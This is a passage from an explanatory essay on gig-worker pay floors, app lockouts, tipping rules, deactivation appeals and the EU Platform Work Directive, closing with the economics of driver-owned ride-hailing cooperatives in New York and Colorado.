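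This is strong evidence that the screens caused the fall, since the two companies made the change only in New York and tips on rival apps held steady. The department estimates that couriers had lost $554 million in tips by June 2025. It says the floor added $1.2 billion to their pay over the same period, so the lost tips cancelled out nearly half of the gain.

The exact loss depends on what customers would have tipped otherwise. By 2025, couriers were losing $2.90 a delivery compared with the old average tip of $3.66, or $1.41 compared with the $2.17 on rival apps. Some customers would probably have tipped less because of higher fees, even with the old screens.

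Uber Eats and Instacart also removed tipping at checkout in Seattle. The share of deliveries there that came with a tip fell from 92.8 per cent in December 2023 to 44.1 per cent two months later, according to Gridwise data in Food On Demand's *2026 gig mobility report shows trends shaping the gig economy*. An and colleagues calculate that regular couriers' monthly earnings would have risen if tips per delivery had stayed the same. They can't tell whether the apps moved the tip to make higher fees easier for customers to accept or to turn couriers against the law. If the companies wanted to turn couriers against the law, they might restore tipping at checkout once they accept that the pay floor is permanent, and the long-run effect on earnings would be better than the study found.

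Documented's *NYC Delivery Workers Earned $104M Extra in Tips Under New City Law* reports that two New York City laws have required apps to let customers tip at checkout since 26 January 2026. Customers must be able to select a tip of at least 10 per cent or enter their own amount, and they can still leave nothing. Average tips rose from $1.18 a delivery in the four weeks before the change to $2.29 in the four weeks after. By late July the city estimated that couriers had received an extra $104 million, a pace of $184 million a year.

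That is less than half of the $390 million a year that the department had predicted if the apps brought back the options they use elsewhere. The law let the apps use different checkout screens in New York than in other cities, and Uber Eats and DoorDash have at times set lower default tips there. The pay floor therefore needed a further rule about the checkout screen, and the apps could still partly avoid that rule.

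### Who pays for a lockout

Chamber of Progress argues that New York's pay floor raised couriers' pay and locked 28,000 of them out. That number matches the fall in the count of workers making deliveries, from about 87,000 in early 2022 to 59,000 in the third quarter of 2024. The comparison starts almost two years before enforcement and ends at the count's lowest point, from which it has partly recovered. The count also includes couriers on two apps twice, so someone who gave up one app appears as a lost worker. The group's website gives a higher figure, more than 42,000.

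Chamber of Progress acknowledges the double counting, and its broader point still holds. Uber Eats once had more than 27,000 people on its New York waiting list. Some may never have delivered for it, and others were probably working for a rival, but many wanted work and couldn't get it. Streetsblog NYC (2024) reported during a courier protest that DoorDash denied using lockouts but said it had changed how couriers got access.

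People who used to deliver for an hour or two when it suited them lose most. Apps prefer to give scarce places to couriers who work long, regular hours, so the floor favours people whose main job is delivery over students or parents who fit it around other things. In the worked example, limiting the app to 800 couriers shuts out 460 people who would have worked for $12 an hour. They lose less than $12 an hour because they can earn about that much elsewhere, but somebody with a sick child and only the odd free hour may not have that option.

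James Parrott, the economist who advised the city on the rule, told Streetsblog NYC that the companies should not have recruited so many couriers. He pointed out in *Will NYC's New Pay Standard Deliver for Restaurant Delivery Workers?* that the apps had sometimes blocked log-ins before the pay floor. Under the old system, surplus couriers cost the apps almost nothing but made all couriers wait longer. Lockouts shift that burden to the couriers who can't log in.

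Parrott and Chamber of Progress disagree about whether this is a fair trade, but both treat control over the number of couriers as central to New York's higher earnings. Chamber of Progress adds that New York is denser, which makes it easier to combine orders, and that its floor rose in stages. Both factors may have helped. Still, the clearest contrast between the two cities is in waiting time, which fell by two-thirds in New York and rose in Seattle. Parrott, in *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*, argues that Seattle's apps could also have managed their pool of couriers but chose not to. They had little to gain from it because they did not have to pay for idle time.

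A city can also limit entry itself. New York has capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles, according to Equitable Growth's *New evidence on the success of gig-worker pay standards for ride-hail drivers*, and has set minimum pay for their drivers since 2019. In *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*, Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020) used data on 500 million trips and found that driver pay rose by about 9 per cent in the first year. They could not attribute the whole rise to the pay floor because a congestion charge took effect at the same time. A cap on vehicles is public and the same for every company, whereas each driver has to find out about a lockout from the app.

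### How a lockout can lower the floor itself

The ride-hailing rule gave Uber a further reason to lock drivers out, because having fewer idle drivers lowers the minimum pay for each trip. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025) sets that minimum with a formula that includes the utilisation rate, so that pay for time with passengers also covers time without them. If the target is $30 an hour and drivers carry passengers half the time, companies must pay $60 for each hour with a passenger. If utilisation rises to 60 per cent, the required pay falls to $50.

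In May 2024 Uber began locking drivers out when demand was low, sometimes in the middle of a shift, and Lyft followed. Some drivers said their pay fell by as much as half, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024). The time a driver spends locked out is not recorded as time without a passenger, so recorded utilisation rises. The city can then set a lower rate per trip when it next updates the formula. A driver who still has a passenger for only half of her real working day would earn $25 an hour under the new rate instead of $30.

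The NYC Comptroller, Brad Lander, claimed that inflated utilisation rates could cost drivers more than $1 billion a year. This figure is best read as an upper estimate, because Lander was warning about future rates while campaigning alongside the drivers' union.

The city first negotiated with Uber, which agreed in the summer of 2024 to phase out lockouts if Lyft kept its own utilisation high enough, City Limits reported. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, the drivers' union, called the deal a giveaway. In June 2025 the commission made rules instead. Companies must give 72 hours' notice of a lockout and can't lock a driver out for at least 16 hours after she starts accepting trips, according to a *New York Times* story relayed by the website *Once upon a time…*. Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* reported that drivers also got a raise of about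 5 per cent, less than the commission had first proposed.

The new limits make a driver's day more predictable but still let companies control the number of drivers. Couriers on delivery apps have less protection. A 2025 city law restricts account deactivations but does not cover temporary lockouts.

### Lawsuits, surcharges and threats to leave

Companies have also gone to court to stop pay floors before they took effect. The main delivery apps sued New York in July 2023, lost in September and lost an appeal in November, according to Caribbean Life's *First annual increase in minimum pay rate for app-based restaurant delivery workers*. The lawsuits still delayed the higher pay by almost five months. Uber Eats and DoorDash later sued to block the tipping rules and failed.

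In Seattle, DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added a flat fee of about $5 to each order, which DoorDash labelled as a response to regulation. The fee covers about 70 per cent of the average $7.15 increase in base pay per delivery. Instacart added a $5.99 fee to each New York order when the city extended its pay floor to grocery delivery in January 2026. Visible surcharges recover the companies' costs and also encourage customers to blame regulators for them.

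A platform's threat to leave a city is stronger, because it puts passengers' rides at risk as well as drivers' pay. In March 2024 the Minneapolis City Council overrode the mayor's veto to set a ride-hailing minimum of $1.40 a mile and 51 cents a minute. Uber and Lyft announced that they would stop operating there on 1 May. The threat was credible because both had left Austin, Texas, in 2016 over fingerprint checks for drivers, and returned a year later after the state overrode the city's rules.

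The council postponed its law until July. In May the state legislature replaced it with a minimum of $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute for the whole of Minnesota, and the companies stayed. A ten-mile trip that takes 20 minutes would have paid at least $24.20 under the city's law and pays at least $19 under the state's. Drivers outside the city gained a pay floor, but the minimum for Minneapolis drivers is about a fifth lower than the one their council had voted for. The companies used the threat of exit against a city much as Hirschman expected customers to use it against an organisation.

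Gig companies wrote California's pay floor. A 2019 state law would have made most drivers employees, and when a court ordered Uber and Lyft to comply in August 2020, they threatened to shut down in the state. An appeals court gave them more time. That November voters approved the companies' ballot measure, Proposition 22, which keeps drivers as contractors and guarantees them 120 per cent of the local minimum wage for the time between accepting a trip and completing it. The companies must also pay at least 30 cents per mile driven during that time, adjusted for inflation, and contribute to health insurance for people who drive enough hours.

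Like Seattle's floor, California's guarantee does not cover waiting time. At the state's minimum wage of $16.90, it comes to $20.28 for each hour on trips. A driver who spends 60 per cent of her time on trips is therefore guaranteed $12.17 for each hour online, plus a mileage payment. The US tax authority put the cost of running a car at 70 cents a mile in 2025, so the mileage payment covers only about half of her costs on trips and none of her costs between them.

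Uber can't withdraw Proposition 22's pay floor as it could a promise of its own, and California's Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024. But most amendments require a seven-eighths vote of the legislature, which makes the floor at least as hard to raise as to lower.

### Would a voluntary guarantee do as well?

Lyft has promised drivers a 70 per cent share, which Li and colleagues see as a substitute for pay laws. The promise is a voluntary version of the commission cap that Fisher favours. After it began, passengers in busy areas waited less and Lyft's revenue rose, according to NYU Stern's (2026) summary of the research. Full-time drivers increased their hours more than part-time drivers did. The researchers, whom Lyft did not pay, argue that drivers understand a simple share more easily than a formula with rates per minute and mile, and that a share leaves prices to the market.

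These gains may depend on Lyft being the only company to make the promise. Lyft could take drivers from a larger rival, then use them to offer passengers shorter waits and win some of the rival's trips. If Uber had matched the guarantee, Lyft would have gained less, and new drivers attracted to both apps could have made all drivers wait longer between trips, as they did in Seattle.

A platform could also pay for waiting time by promising an hourly rate for all logged-in time, but it would then have the same reason New York's apps have to restrict who can log in.

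## Can the law make platforms answer for automated decisions?

A pay floor doesn't help a driver whose account the company has closed. Suppose Uber's software flags a driver for fraud because she keeps taking longer routes than the map suggests, when she was driving around a closed bridge. Uber removes her account and takes 40 days to accept her explanation. If she usually earned $150 a day, she has lost $6,000.

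In most of the United States she could appeal through the app, but no law written for platform workers would entitle her to a reason, an outside hearing or the $6,000. A few places do have such laws, and her case would go quite differently there.

| Rules | Before removal | Review by the company | Outside decision | Lost earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Notice | Informal process | Panel with a neutral member | Back pay with interest |
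| Colorado | Notice | Appeal under a published procedure | Civil suit | Compensation |
| New York City (blocked by a court) | 14 days' notice, but none in fraud cases | Informal process | City department | Back pay |
| EU directive (where national law applies it) | Written reasons by the day of removal | Reply within two weeks | Court or other dispute body | Compensation if the company infringed her rights |

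Requiring a platform to give reasons for its decisions has little effect unless someone outside the company can reject those reasons. Who hears a driver's appeal therefore matters more than how much warning the driver gets.

### Appeals in Washington State

Seattle adopted the first American law against unfair deactivation in 2020, and in 2022 Washington State extended the protection to all its ride-hailing drivers. *FARESHARE* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the state system works. A company needs just cause to remove a driver, meaning a fair reason supported by evidence. The state's largest drivers' union runs the appeals centre and first tries to settle each case with the company. If that fails, the case goes to a panel that includes a neutral member accepted by both sides, and the panel's decision is binding. In the example, the union could show the panel that the bridge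 was closed, and Uber would have to justify the removal instead of repeating that its software had detected fraud.

Back pay depends on the driver's average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before the removal, plus 12 per cent interest. A driver who made $12,600 in those 84 days averaged $150 a day, so she would be owed $6,000 before interest for 40 lost days. Seattle's rules also set a flat rate of $200 a day, rising with inflation, for cases where the company won't supply the driver's records or accept hers. At that rate Uber would owe this driver $8,000, so it has a reason to produce the records. If she had averaged $250 a day, the flat rate would save Uber $2,000 and give it a reason to dispute her figures.

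Union staff used to spend hours working out the sum, because they had to collect screenshots of each driver's earnings and type the numbers into a spreadsheet. Rao and colleagues built FareShare with the union to do this automatically. It imports a driver's trips and earnings and produces a report the union can use in arbitration. They found it could cut the time to gather the records from 25 minutes to two and a half, and the time to write the report from two or three hours to two minutes. FareShare also let the union's lawyers check the figures companies supplied.

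In three months, 178 people signed up for FareShare. If all of them had needed a report, the tool would have saved the union roughly 400 to 600 hours. But signing up did not guarantee a successful claim, and some drivers were alarmed by security warnings that the platforms sent when FareShare connected to their accounts. Platforms could also break the connection by changing how drivers log in.

The best evidence that the procedure helps drivers is an earlier study, cited by Rao and colleagues, which found that platforms in Washington overturned 80 per cent of the deactivations that drivers appealed. In Chicago, fewer than 4 per cent of removed drivers ever got their accounts back. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the Washington figure counts only drivers who appealed. If one removed driver in 20 appealed and 80 per cent of them won, 4 per cent of all removed drivers would return.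 Most drivers who appeal therefore have something to gain, but the 80 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how many removals are mistaken, because drivers with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Colorado's 2024 law requires companies to tell drivers about fares, publish their deactivation procedures and hear appeals. Drivers can also sue, and the state certifies an organisation to represent them. Companies must report regularly on the accounts they close, which would let outsiders compare Uber's removals with Lyft's. They could not make that comparison from a single driver's appeal.

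### New York's law and the safety argument

New York City's Local Law 52 of 2026 would have given ride-hailing drivers similar protection. Companies could have removed a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason or because another law required it, according to the New York City Council's *Wrongful deactivation of high-volume for-hire vehicle drivers* (2024). They would have had to give 14 days' notice, except in cases of fraud, account sharing or alleged misconduct such as violence or sexual harassment. The driver in the example would therefore have had no warning. She could have tried to settle with Uber or asked the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to investigate. If the department had found the removal wrongful, she would have been entitled to have her account restored and to receive back pay.

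The council passed the law by 40 votes to 7 in December 2025 and overrode the mayor's veto in January. Uber and Lyft sued in June. Wiessner (2026) reported in *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing* that on 21 July, a week before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge barred the city from enforcing it while the case continues.

The companies argued that the law would keep unsafe drivers on the road, including people accused of sexual misconduct. The law's exceptions partly address this, since a company could still remove an accused driver the same day. But the driver could then complain to the city, and the company's only evidence might be a report from a passenger who doesn't want to testify. If one in five such reports were true, a company that removed everyone accused would remove four innocent drivers for each dangerous one. Many passengers would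 accept that ratio, but drivers are unlikely to.

The companies had a stronger objection to the law's retroactive effect. It could have required them to take back drivers they had removed since 2019 solely because those drivers had received no notice. A company that had followed the rules of the time would have had to reopen cases several years old.

The judge, Gregory Woods, relied on the constitutional limit on laws that interfere with existing contracts. A law that severely changes such contracts must pursue a significant public purpose by reasonable means. Woods thought the companies would probably show that the law protected "a narrow class of drivers" and served no broader interest. The ruling was preliminary, so the city could still win the case.

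The point about a narrow class is open to question, because although few drivers lose their accounts in any one year, many more change how they work to avoid losing them. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch write in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that drivers in a dozen countries said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. A rule against unfair removal might therefore make some trips safer, and safety is the interest the companies say they are defending.

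The ruling leaves cities some room to legislate, because the constitutional limit protects contracts that already exist. A law that applied only to new contracts and did not reach back to 2019 would face a weaker objection. Drivers in Massachusetts are bargaining over the same protection and could get it through a contract the companies sign.

### What the European directive adds

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that software makes alone, a weakness the Amsterdam rulings exposed. The EU's Platform Work Directive also covers decisions that software supports, so a company can't avoid explaining itself by adding a human reviewer. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms protect everyone who works through a platform, whether or not they are employees.

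The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) would require a human to make any decision to suspend the driver who avoided the bridge or close her account (Article 10). Article 11 would entitle her to written reasons by the day the decision took effect, and to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it. She could ask for a review, and the company would have to send a reasoned reply within two weeks.

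The company must correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights within two weeks of making it, but its two weeks to reply start only when the worker makes a request. A driver who takes ten days to gather evidence about the bridge may get her answer after the deadline for correcting the mistake has passed.

A more serious gap is that the company must correct a decision or pay compensation only if the decision infringes the worker's rights. An employee can usually rely on national law against unfair dismissal. But if a self-employed driver gets clear reasons from a competent person who is wrong about the bridge, she may struggle to identify a right that the company has infringed. The directive improves her chances of persuading Uber, but it doesn't give her the general protection against removal without just cause that drivers in Washington have.

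Article 11 also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation generally requires a platform to give these users reasons and 30 days' notice before ending its service to them. Platforms and drivers may well end up in court over which rules apply.

Employment status therefore matters even to someone who only wants her account back. Article 5 requires countries to presume that a worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. The European Commission originally wanted EU-wide criteria, but governments could not agree, and Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, explain that the final version leaves most of the detail to each country. Drivers who do the same work for the same company could still be employees in one country and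 contractors in another.

Parekh and Bell work for Littler, a law firm that represents employers. A partner in its Irish office expects companies to rebut the presumption in many cases, for instance by showing that the worker doesn't have to do the job in person. A delivery platform that lets couriers send a substitute could use this argument even if hardly any of them do. A Littler colleague in France expects the shift in the burden of proof to bring more claims. Both could be right, since more workers may sue and many may lose.

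For contracts that began before 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date. Governments also need not use it in tax or social security cases, so a worker could win employee status in a labour court while the state still had to prove separately that the platform owed contributions for her.

### Banned data and disclosed software

Article 7 bans some uses of data outright. A platform may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data about them while they are not working or offering to work. It also may not use these systems to infer a worker's health, migration status or union membership, or to predict whether a worker will join a union or go on strike. The bans apply from the start of recruitment.

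These rules matter for organising as well as privacy. Some drivers have worried that Uber watches what they write online. Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, and forbids them from monitoring it. A union could use this to reach drivers directly, much as the contact list in Massachusetts allows. Article 7 would bar a company from running software over posts on a public forum to predict a strike, but it does not clearly stop the company from reading them.

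The directive also bans software that identifies a worker by searching a database of faces. Comparing a driver's selfie with an earlier photo of the same driver seems to remain lawful. A driver who fails such a check because he has shaved could still be locked out, as some Massachusetts drivers were, but Article 10 would require a person to make that decision.

Under Article 9, drivers would learn much more about how the software treats them. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their automated systems, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the results. They must do so by the first day of work, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. If Uber's software sends fewer good trips to drivers who accept every offer, a driver in a country that applies the directive should be able to find out.

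She could also ask for an explanation of a particular fare, because the directive's definition of an automated decision includes the price of each job. But a human doesn't have to set the fare, and the explanation doesn't have to include what Uber offered other drivers.

Another part of Article 9 could make it easier for workers to leave a platform. They have a right to take their ratings and reviews with them, and the platform must send the data directly to a third party if they ask. A courier with 2,000 good deliveries would not have to start from nothing at a rival that recognised that record, but the directive doesn't require rivals to do so. A platform that uses its ratings to keep workers from leaving has little reason to make newcomers' ratings count.

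Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing a new system or substantially changing an old one, but they can then proceed as planned. Under Article 13, the representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for it. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems every two years, with the representatives taking part.

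Many platform workers have no representatives for platforms to consult. Parekh and Bell report that in January 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to treat a delivery area run purely through an app as an establishment that could have its own works council, the elected body that normally exercises consultation rights there. In Ireland, employers often don't recognise unions at all. Where there are no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform only to inform workers in writing, and most of them will get this information as a message in the app.

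### A deadline that most countries missed

An EU directive binds governments, and a worker can't normally enforce it against a company until her country has written it into national law. The deadline for the Platform Work Directive was 2 December 2026. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to a count by the news site EUobserver summarised in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

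Even the successes are recent and may change little. *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, from the news agency ELTA, reported that Lithuania's parliament passed its law on 1 December, and 15min's *Nuo sausio* reported that the changes apply only from January. In Estonia, Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026) reported that, before the law passed, the ride-hailing company Bolt and the delivery company Wolt said they expected no serious changes and could carry on in the same way. Their confidence suggests that they don't expect the presumption to turn many of their workers into employees, though companies tend to reassure investors and couriers about new laws.

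Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published even a draft by the start of December, Simet and Bacciarelli write, and France's labour minister had said that France would be late. Unions warned that other governments planned to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Article 26 forbids countries to use the directive as grounds for reducing platform workers' existing protection, though a government could give some other reason.

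Germany has a further problem because food delivery platforms there use subcontractors. When a courier loses access to the app, the platform may say it never employed him, while the subcontractor says it never made the decision. The directive requires countries to give subcontracted workers the same protection but lets them choose how, for example by making both companies liable. The Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labour for this reason.

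The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in turning directives into national law. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million, about 40 cents per resident, over a whistle-blower protection directive that should have become law by December 2021. The threat of fines probably speeds governments up a little, but drivers in the slowest countries may wait years for rights that drivers in Italy already have.

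### Spain had a law before it had compliance

Spain offers the best evidence of what happens after such a law passes. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees. In 2021 the government passed the "rider law", which presumed that all delivery couriers were employees and gave their representatives a right to information about the algorithms that managed them. EUobserver reported that some companies changed their practices, but that Glovo, the largest, went on using self-employed couriers.

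Researchers writing in Social Europe concluded that one platform had changed its operations after the law in order to avoid complying, without giving workers any more independence. Workers, unions, labour inspectors and even middle managers knew about the problem, yet a year after the law took effect the authorities had enforced no penalty against the company. The platform had also tolerated couriers renting accounts from other people, which allowed migrants without papers to work but left them with no standing to complain.

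Glovo announced in December 2024 that it would employ its Spanish couriers, more than three years after the rider law and one day before its co-founder Oscar Pierre was due to give evidence in a criminal investigation in Barcelona. It also faced a growing bill from labour inspectors. Simet and Bacciarelli put the contributions and fines that Spain now seeks from it at about €450 million. The timing suggests that the prospect of criminal charges and a very large debt influenced the company more than the law's presumption of employment did. But without that presumption, inspectors would have found it harder to build up the debt.

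The directive's presumption would cover more kinds of work than Spain's, which applies only to delivery, so drivers, cleaners and others who work through apps in Spain should gain. But governments can leave social security cases out of the directive's presumption, so some countries could end up with a rule like Spain's without the claim for unpaid contributions that gave it force.

### The global treaty

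The International Labour Organization's Convention 193, adopted on 12 June 2026, applies similar ideas worldwide. Governments that ratify it must make platforms tell workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work, and explain how those systems affect their working conditions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), governments must also protect workers from discriminatory or otherwise unlawful deactivation. Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, says platforms can't avoid these duties by working through intermediaries or from another country.

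The convention is weaker than the directive on account closure, the issue that matters most to the driver in the example. Under the directive, a person must make the decision to close her account. The convention lets her ask for a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement", so software could still remove her before a person looks at the case. The word "appropriate" also leaves governments plenty of latitude. Negotiators meant to produce a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, but they ran out of time.

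ILO member governments must put the convention before their parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year, but that body doesn't have to approve it, and a country that doesn't ratify takes on no duties under it. Neither the United States nor Britain voted for it, so drivers in these two large ride-hailing markets are unlikely to benefit soon. The convention may be more useful in countries with no rules on platform work, where governments can use its text as a starting point.

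### Fines, court cases and restored accounts

European regulators have imposed large fines over automated decisions, but it is less clear how much they will collect. According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber four times, for a total of about €1.13 billion, and Uber is contesting all but the smallest, a €600,000 fine from 2018. In 2024, Uber's appeal against a €290 million fine suspended payment until a final decision (Euronews, 2024). An analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, nearly 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

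The latest fine, €825 million for automated deactivations, equals about 1.9 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, or roughly a week's revenue. The legal maximum is 4 per cent, and the directive sets the same maximum for breaches of its own rules on algorithms. A penalty that large can change how a company treats all its drivers, but the authority does not reopen individual accounts, so the driver who avoided the bridge would still have to bring her own case.

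Uber says its policies now include human review and let drivers contest a suspension (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). This changes drivers' terms if the reviewers do the job properly. The Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's earlier reviews were little more than a formality. The Dutch privacy authority has since proposed guidance under which reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it.

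Smaller fines have a mixed record. Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, €2.6 million in 2021 over how it managed couriers by algorithm, and €5 million in November 2024. The second case came after a courier died in a road accident in Florence and the company sent an automatic message closing his account. The authority also banned Foodinho from using couriers' facial recognition data. The second fine suggests that the first was too small to make the company change its systems thoroughly.

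Courts have sometimes got further by dealing with working conditions as a whole. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's software unlawfully penalised couriers who missed booked shifts, even if they were ill or on strike, by giving them less access to later ones. In 2026 Milan judges put Glovo's and Deliveroo's Italian companies under court supervision in a labour exploitation case. Deliveroo's Italian company will pay its workers 40 per cent more as a result, according to a news report that Simet and Bacciarelli cite. A rise of that size is worth more to most couriers than an explanation of the algorithm, but couriers elsewhere can't count on a similar one.

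Washington's appeals have done the most to get individual drivers back to work, though the sums at stake are far smaller. The procedure works partly because the union takes the cases and someone outside the company can decide them. European drivers can go to court, or unions can sue on their behalf, and Article 21 of the directive lets judges order a platform to produce even confidential evidence. But a court case over $6,000 can easily cost more than it recovers, so many drivers will depend on a union or campaign group willing to take it on.

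The European Commission has proposed rewriting the GDPR article on which the €825 million fine rests. Under the new wording, a company could leave a decision entirely to software, even if a person could have made it, as long as one of the permitted grounds applied. PPC Land points out that the analysis of Uber's deactivations would have been different under this wording. The directive would still require a person to close a driver's account, but only in countries that had written it into national law.

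## Can workers do better by owning the platform?

Drivers in Washington State can win back their accounts and couriers in New York have a guaranteed hourly rate, but the companies still write the software. In a platform cooperative, the people who work through the app own the business, elect its board and share any profit. Trebor Scholz, a scholar at The New School, named the idea in 2014, when he argued that workers could copy the technology behind companies such as Uber and run it themselves. He later edited a book on the subject with Nathan Schneider, who co-wrote *Effective Voice*.

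In Hirschman's terms, a cooperative offers both exit and voice. A driver who dislikes Uber's fares can move some of her hours to the cooperative and, as a member, vote on how it sets its own fares. Her vote is effective voice in the strict sense if the board must follow the result and can carry it out.

### What a bigger share is worth

The best-known American example is the Drivers Cooperative in New York, which opened to the public in May 2021. It gave each driver who joined one share and one vote, and kept 15 per cent of the fare, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). Its co-founder Erik Forman said that passengers paid 5 per cent less than on Uber while drivers earned 30 per cent more, according to the Aspen Institute's *Erik Forman, Co-Founder, The Drivers Cooperative*.

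Both claims can be true only if Uber keeps a large enough share of the fare. If Uber charges $40 for a trip, the cooperative charges $38 and pays the driver $32.30. If Uber keeps 25 per cent, its driver gets $30, so the cooperative pays about 8 per cent more. The gain reaches 30 per cent only if Uber keeps about 38 per cent. By 2024 the cooperative was claiming on its website that drivers earned 8 to 10 per cent more per trip, CBS News reported.

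Drivers also need enough trips to earn more from a cooperative. Fisher puts Uber drivers' share of fares in 2017 at 66 per cent and their utilisation at 51 per cent. A cooperative that charged 5 per cent less and gave drivers 85 per cent of fares would pay them 22 per cent more for each hour with a passenger. They would lose that advantage if their utilisation fell below 42 per cent.

### The distance to the nearest free car

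Ride-hailing has a network effect, meaning the service improves as more people use it. More drivers shorten waits, which attracts passengers, and more passengers give drivers a reason to log in. A new platform starts with few drivers and few passengers.

Suppose free cars are scattered at random, with *D* of them per square mile. A circle of radius *r* around a passenger contains π*r*²*D* cars on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−π*Dr*²). That is also the chance that the nearest car is further away than *r*. Adding up this chance over every possible distance gives the average distance to the nearest car:

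average distance = 1 / (2 × √*D*)

| Free cars per square mile | Average distance to the nearest | Time at 15 miles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 miles | 24 seconds |
| 1 | 0.5 miles | 2 minutes |
| 0.04 | 2.5 miles | 10 minutes |

These are straight-line distances, so real journeys take longer. The square root helps small platforms, because a company with 25 times as many free cars has its nearest car only five times closer. Passengers would wait about a minute and a half longer for a cooperative with one free car per square mile than for a company with 25, and some might accept that for a cheaper ride.

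A drivers' cooperative would have difficulty keeping one free car per square mile. A city of 150 square miles, about the size of Denver, would need 150 free cars at any moment. If drivers spend half their time on trips, 300 must be online. Keeping 300 online around the clock takes 50,400 hours a week, or 2,520 drivers working 20 hours each. If a trip takes 25 minutes, including the drive to the passenger, the cooperative needs about 60,000 trips a week to keep those drivers busy half the time. It would need fewer trips if it closed at night, but still tens of thousands.

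Multi-homing makes it easier for the cooperative to get started, since drivers can leave its app open while they work for Uber. But a driver who has just accepted an Uber trip isn't free, and one who is close to a Quest bonus may turn down the cooperative's passenger. Passengers are harder still to attract, since riders in New York rarely compare even Uber and Lyft.

### New York: 12,000 recruits and about 100 drivers at work

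In *The Blown Head Gasket Effect*, Tortorici (2026) traces what happened to the New York cooperative, using 16 interviews and several months of observation. In 2022 it had more than 9,000 drivers signed up, completed 165,000 trips and took in $6.1 million. That is about 450 trips a day, or 18 a year per driver. It had raised $300,000 from foundations and $1.6 million through crowdfunding.

Much of that money went into software. The cooperative spent $600,000 on its app in 2022 alone, and engineering and maintenance later cost nearly $50,000 a month, about as much as it had left after paying drivers. At the 2022 average of $37 a trip, a 15 per cent share brings in $5.55, so the cooperative needed about 9,000 trips a month just to pay for the app. At the same monthly cost, a platform with a million trips a month would spend five cents on each.

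The app also had faults that made drivers lose rides. It couldn't verify that a driver had completed a job, which let the brokers who subcontracted work to the cooperative withhold payment. When Tortorici tried to book a ride from a New York airport in April 2024, the app was down because the cooperative had stopped paying for Google's mapping service.

By that summer the cooperative had lost about 60 per cent of its 2022 revenue. It still advertised 12,000 drivers, but fewer than 50 worked for it full-time and about another 50 part-time or occasionally. They no longer competed with Uber. They drove disabled passengers under subcontracts for the city's paratransit service and received jobs through another company's software.

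Tortorici's title compares the cooperative to an engine with a failed seal. Engineers in New York typically charged $150 to $200 an hour, while drivers earned $20 to $40 and wanted to spend less on technology. Engineers resigned in groups in 2022 and 2023, and Forman stepped down in October 2023. He and some of the engineers continued developing the app through a new company, which left the cooperative without an app for some months.

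Most members Tortorici interviewed blamed the app for the decline. He also attributes it to the cooperative's weak governance, lack of capital and two very large rivals. A better app would still have needed enough passengers to pay for it. The cooperative elected a new board in September 2024, and by September 2025 it had reconnected with its app.

### Colorado: a better app and 2,000 rides a month

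The next main user of the New York software was the Drivers Cooperative–Colorado, which launched in September 2024. It keeps 20 per cent of the fare, has no surge pricing and shows drivers what each passenger pays. Its app also failed. According to Denver7's *Drivers Cooperative Colorado relaunches with new app and expanded services*, the cooperative suspended service in April 2025 over technical problems and had never got its drivers access to Denver's airport.

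It reopened that July with software from TADA, a ride-hailing company based in Singapore. Westword's *Driver-Owned Ridershare App Relaunches With Improved Service, Same Benefits for Drivers* reports that TADA owns the technology and that passengers pay 60 cents a trip towards it. The cooperative then had more than 1,200 drivers and hoped to have 8,000 to 10,000.

In 2026 the cooperative still had about 1,200 drivers, with 90 to 100 logged in at a time and some 2,000 rides a month, up from 1,500 before the shutdown, according to GEO's *Drivers Cooperative wants to treat drivers better, but faces one big challenge*. But the manager told Jacobin that it represented more than 4,000 drivers, and Shareable's *Driving change* separates 620 members from 3,000 drivers on the "ownership track". The number of rides is a better guide than these headcounts to what the cooperative does for drivers' incomes.

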